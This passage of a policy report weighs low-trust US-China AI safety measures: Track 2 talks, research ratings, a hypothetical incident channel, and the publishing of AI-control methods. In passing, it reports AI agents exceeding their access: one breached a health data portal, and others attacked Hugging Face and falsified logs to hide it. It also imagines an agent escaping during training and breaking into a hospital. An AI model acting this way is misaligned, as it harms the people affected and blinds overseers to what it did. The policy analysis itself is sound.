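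Cheating matters less in this design because neither government promises anything in return for what it hears, though a delegation could still mislead the other side about its country's safety work. Sheehan accepts that Americans could not simply believe a Chinese official who claimed to take a risk "very seriously", but he thinks a long discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about it. He considers trust in the other side's intentions unrealistic, so he wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding. Such discussions would expose ignorance better than bad faith, because well-informed scientists could impress their visitors even if the laboratories at home ignored their advice. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

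He would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for chips, because he thinks a government that adopted those measures as a half-hearted concession would implement them badly.

Bessent planned something similar for the official dialogue. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

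### Choosing subjects that reveal little

In their April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research rivals could do together at least risk. They judged how serious four dangers were in each of four areas of research. Joint work might advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

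| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about a model or data centre) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (writing down good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
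| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concluded that verification and protocols were easier subjects for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. A verification method might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without revealing how the model works. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the host country can inspect them before take-off.

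Verification also has risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helped to write the checking software could hide a flaw that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Protocols are the safest subject because the participants mostly write down what they already know, which also means that neither side would learn much. Even this work could give one side an advantage, since countries and companies have used international standards to favour their own interests. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers did not study how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A low rating therefore means only that joint work would probably do little damage.

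A month later, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that already concerned both countries. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers, in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

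| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias | Testing models; outside audits; registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosing information; legal liability; controls on data and computing power |

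The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety, which few people would consider a strategic trap. They often mean different things by dangerous capabilities. In 2024, a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but classed these answers as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was whether AI would make it easier for someone to build a weapon.

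Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists, while standards bodies work on commercial safety. They also suggest that Track 2 groups compare registration systems and rules triggered by the amount of computing power used in training.

The researchers' evidence is now old for this field. They gathered the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch texts, many of them from Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked. The Chinese position has also changed. The researchers found only some evidence of concern about loss of control, but China's 2026 safety framework discusses AI improving itself. They settled disagreements about the labels by discussion and did not calculate how often the people applying them agreed. Two governments may also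 use the same words about a risk and still be unwilling to discuss it with each other.

### A dialogue about slowing down

The Center for American Progress wanted the September 2026 talks to take up pacing, but the results it proposed for the first meeting required little trust:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
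- a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace development;
- a declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

An incident channel and a standing dialogue were announced in September. The announcements did not define a threat, promise to publish research or mention pacing. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying that the United States could not stop "because the Chinese won't pause".

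The proposed definition takes up Yuyuan Tantian's August demand to separate security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress thought any serious discussion would have to start there. It wanted the American side to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take Chinese questions. The briefing would be fairly persuasive, because a government inventing a danger to slow its rival would probably not choose one that embarrassed its own leading company. But detailed answers might teach the Chinese side how American agents work.

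The think tank also argues that Washington has mostly met Yuyuan Tantian's other condition, that American rules bind American companies first. It cites Washington's restrictions on some American models and its exemption of Chinese open models from its voluntary framework. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This argument is unlikely to satisfy Beijing while the federal framework is secret and the audits are more than a year away.

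The Center for American Progress's best answer to the problem of cheating is for both countries to publish their latest methods for controlling AI, while keeping weights and commercial technology secret. Outsiders would struggle to tell if China withheld its best work. The think tank argues that some American research would be worth publishing anyway, since it would make Chinese models less likely to escape control. Chinese companies might also build the methods into open models that people use around the world.

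It also claims that better control methods do not give a lasting competitive advantage. This is harder to accept, because a future control method might also make models more useful, as training on human feedback did. American laboratories could publish the methods that mainly reduce risk and keep the commercially valuable ones, but they alone would decide which to share.

The think tank argues that self-interest could bring China into the discussion. The Communist Party's first priority is its own survival, which a rogue model could threaten by causing chaos across the country. The Party probably believes it can control Chinese laboratories and worries more that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing has good reason to ask how Washington supervises American companies, but less reason to slow Chinese laboratories.

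### What former officials think could work

Kimmel, the former American diplomat, polled people with experience of such talks about proposals of this kind. In the poll, published in September 2026, seven former American officials and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, both for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

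Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The topics ranked highest on feasibility and value combined included chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; criminals and terrorists; and nuclear risk.

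Open-source software is a natural subject for cooperation because companies and governments in both countries depend on the same programs. But when American engineers report a flaw, Chinese hackers could exploit it before everyone has installed the fix, and vice versa. Kimmel notes that this work would require close cooperation, so it may be less suited to distrustful governments than its rating suggests.

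Biological and chemical threats rank high as areas for cooperation because the two governments' interests align, but Bucknall and colleagues found that tests in these fields can expose specialist knowledge. Officials might do better to start by discussing which threats they test for and leave the test questions until later.

Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic one point lower, the group's average would have fallen by 0.14, which could move the topic across the halfway mark. Kimmel recruited all the former officials through professional contacts, and the other group through contacts and referrals. Some topics came from the list by Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll does not independently support that paper. Most importantly, the poll had no group of Chinese officials, although any agreement would need Beijing's consent.

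Former officials have watched talks collapse over unrelated disputes, while Track 2 participants have seen Chinese and American experts agree in meetings where no one could make commitments for either government. The officials' experience is probably the better guide to what official talks can achieve, but it predates the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, which may have made both governments more willing to act.

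Kimmel recommends a working group that starts by sharing information that is easy to share and moves on to real technical cooperation. He also suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers for public comments, which would require no Chinese cooperation. Washington did the same before setting up the trade board agreed in May.

### A notice about a hospital

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September is the low-trust measure closest to being used. A hypothetical case shows what they still have to settle. An American company is training a model when one of its agents gets onto the open internet and breaks into a Chengdu hospital's network. The records system fails, and doctors postpone operations. The case is plausible. According to VOA, Australia reported in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

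The governments must first decide what triggers a notice. In the same report, Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer system in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Triolo's trigger would require Washington to warn Beijing once it learned of the break-in, while Chan's might let it wait until the records system failed and the hospital already knew something was wrong.

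Washington can't warn Beijing about an AI incident until the company involved reports it. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires this, but companies report to the state, while the channel connects national governments.

Bessent said in November that each country would notify the other of serious incidents linked to its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news site Report. This works better for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can see what they do, than for Chinese open models, whose developers can't monitor the people who download them. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of it only from the news, but many Americans would suspect that it had known and stayed silent.

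A useful notice would have to reveal some things the sender would rather hide.

| Contents of the notice | How it helps the hospital | What Washington may fear to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of entry and internet addresses used | Staff can find and block the agent | How the company's systems connect to the internet |
| Software flaw the agent exploited | Staff can repair it | How good the model is at hacking, or a flaw that American spies also use |
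| Whether the company has stopped the agent | Staff can decide whether to disconnect the network | That an American company lost control of its model |
| Files the agent copied or changed | Doctors know which records to check | Evidence for a lawsuit or a demand for compensation |

The notice could leave out the model's weights, its training data and the experiment's purpose. China would also have secrets to protect. To help trace the agent, Chinese officials might have to explain which systems the agent had reached and how long it had gone unnoticed, which would also be useful to a real attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between the two countries on disclosing information, so agreeing on a standard form would be difficult.

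The details shared about an incident may also be wrong. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their work by falsifying logs. A company could therefore pass false information to a government even if both were honest. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

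Timing might help more than any assurance, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. After an accident, Washington would manage to send a notice before the hospital found the intruder 50% of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would do so only 5% of the time, because a warning would spoil the attack. If an early notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls to

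0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

If the hospital finds the intruder first, the chance that the intrusion was an attack rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. A late notice would lower that chance only a little, because an attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. If an innocent government sent a late notice 90% of the time and an attacker did so 60% of the time, the chance would fall to 56%, still higher than before the hospital found the intruder.

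Faster reporting by companies would make silence from Washington more suspicious. If Washington could give early notice of 80% of accidents, an early notice would reduce the suspected chance of an attack to about 6%, but the absence of one would raise that chance to 83%. An official who had not yet heard from the company would then seem much more likely to be covering up an attack.

A false alarm from Washington might lead the hospital to disconnect its network unnecessarily. Chinese officials might also suspect that the Americans had sent it to test how quickly they reacted, and after several false alarms they would probably stop reacting. The two governments could limit the damage by agreeing that an initial notice may be incomplete and that a correction must follow within a fixed time.

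Somebody must also be available to receive the notice. Triolo expects both countries to need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the two leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A hospital intrusion would usually go to the technical staff, who could compare evidence before politicians made accusations.

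### Would small steps affect the race?

All of these measures could succeed without slowing any training runs. The hospital would receive its warning, and the company could still build a more capable agent. Critics who think the race itself is the main danger can therefore object that the measures address the accidents it produces but not what drives it. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may be insufficient. Kimmel reports a related objection from American hawks, that long negotiations suit a government that wants nothing to change. Both governments might also like to appear responsible by announcing talks without taking any action.

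Supporters reply that larger agreements need working relationships, which governments can't create during an emergency. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) called for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". Sisson similarly thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for future cooperation.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. The American and Chinese militaries already had an emergency telephone link when the PLA declined to connect Austin's call in 2023, so having a channel did not create a habit of using it. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is more encouraging. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping arms control progress. But the two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of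 such tests and were looking for a way to check compliance. The experiment helped leaders who already wanted an agreement, whereas American and Chinese leaders do not yet want one on pacing.

Of these proposals, verification research would arguably do the most to prepare for a larger agreement. Methods for checking how companies use AI chips are still at an early stage, and inspectors would need methods that resist tampering. If the two presidents decided after a disaster to limit frontier AI, they could not wait years for engineers to invent a way to check compliance. The research would not commit either government to a limit, so they could start it while still disagreeing about whether to slow down.
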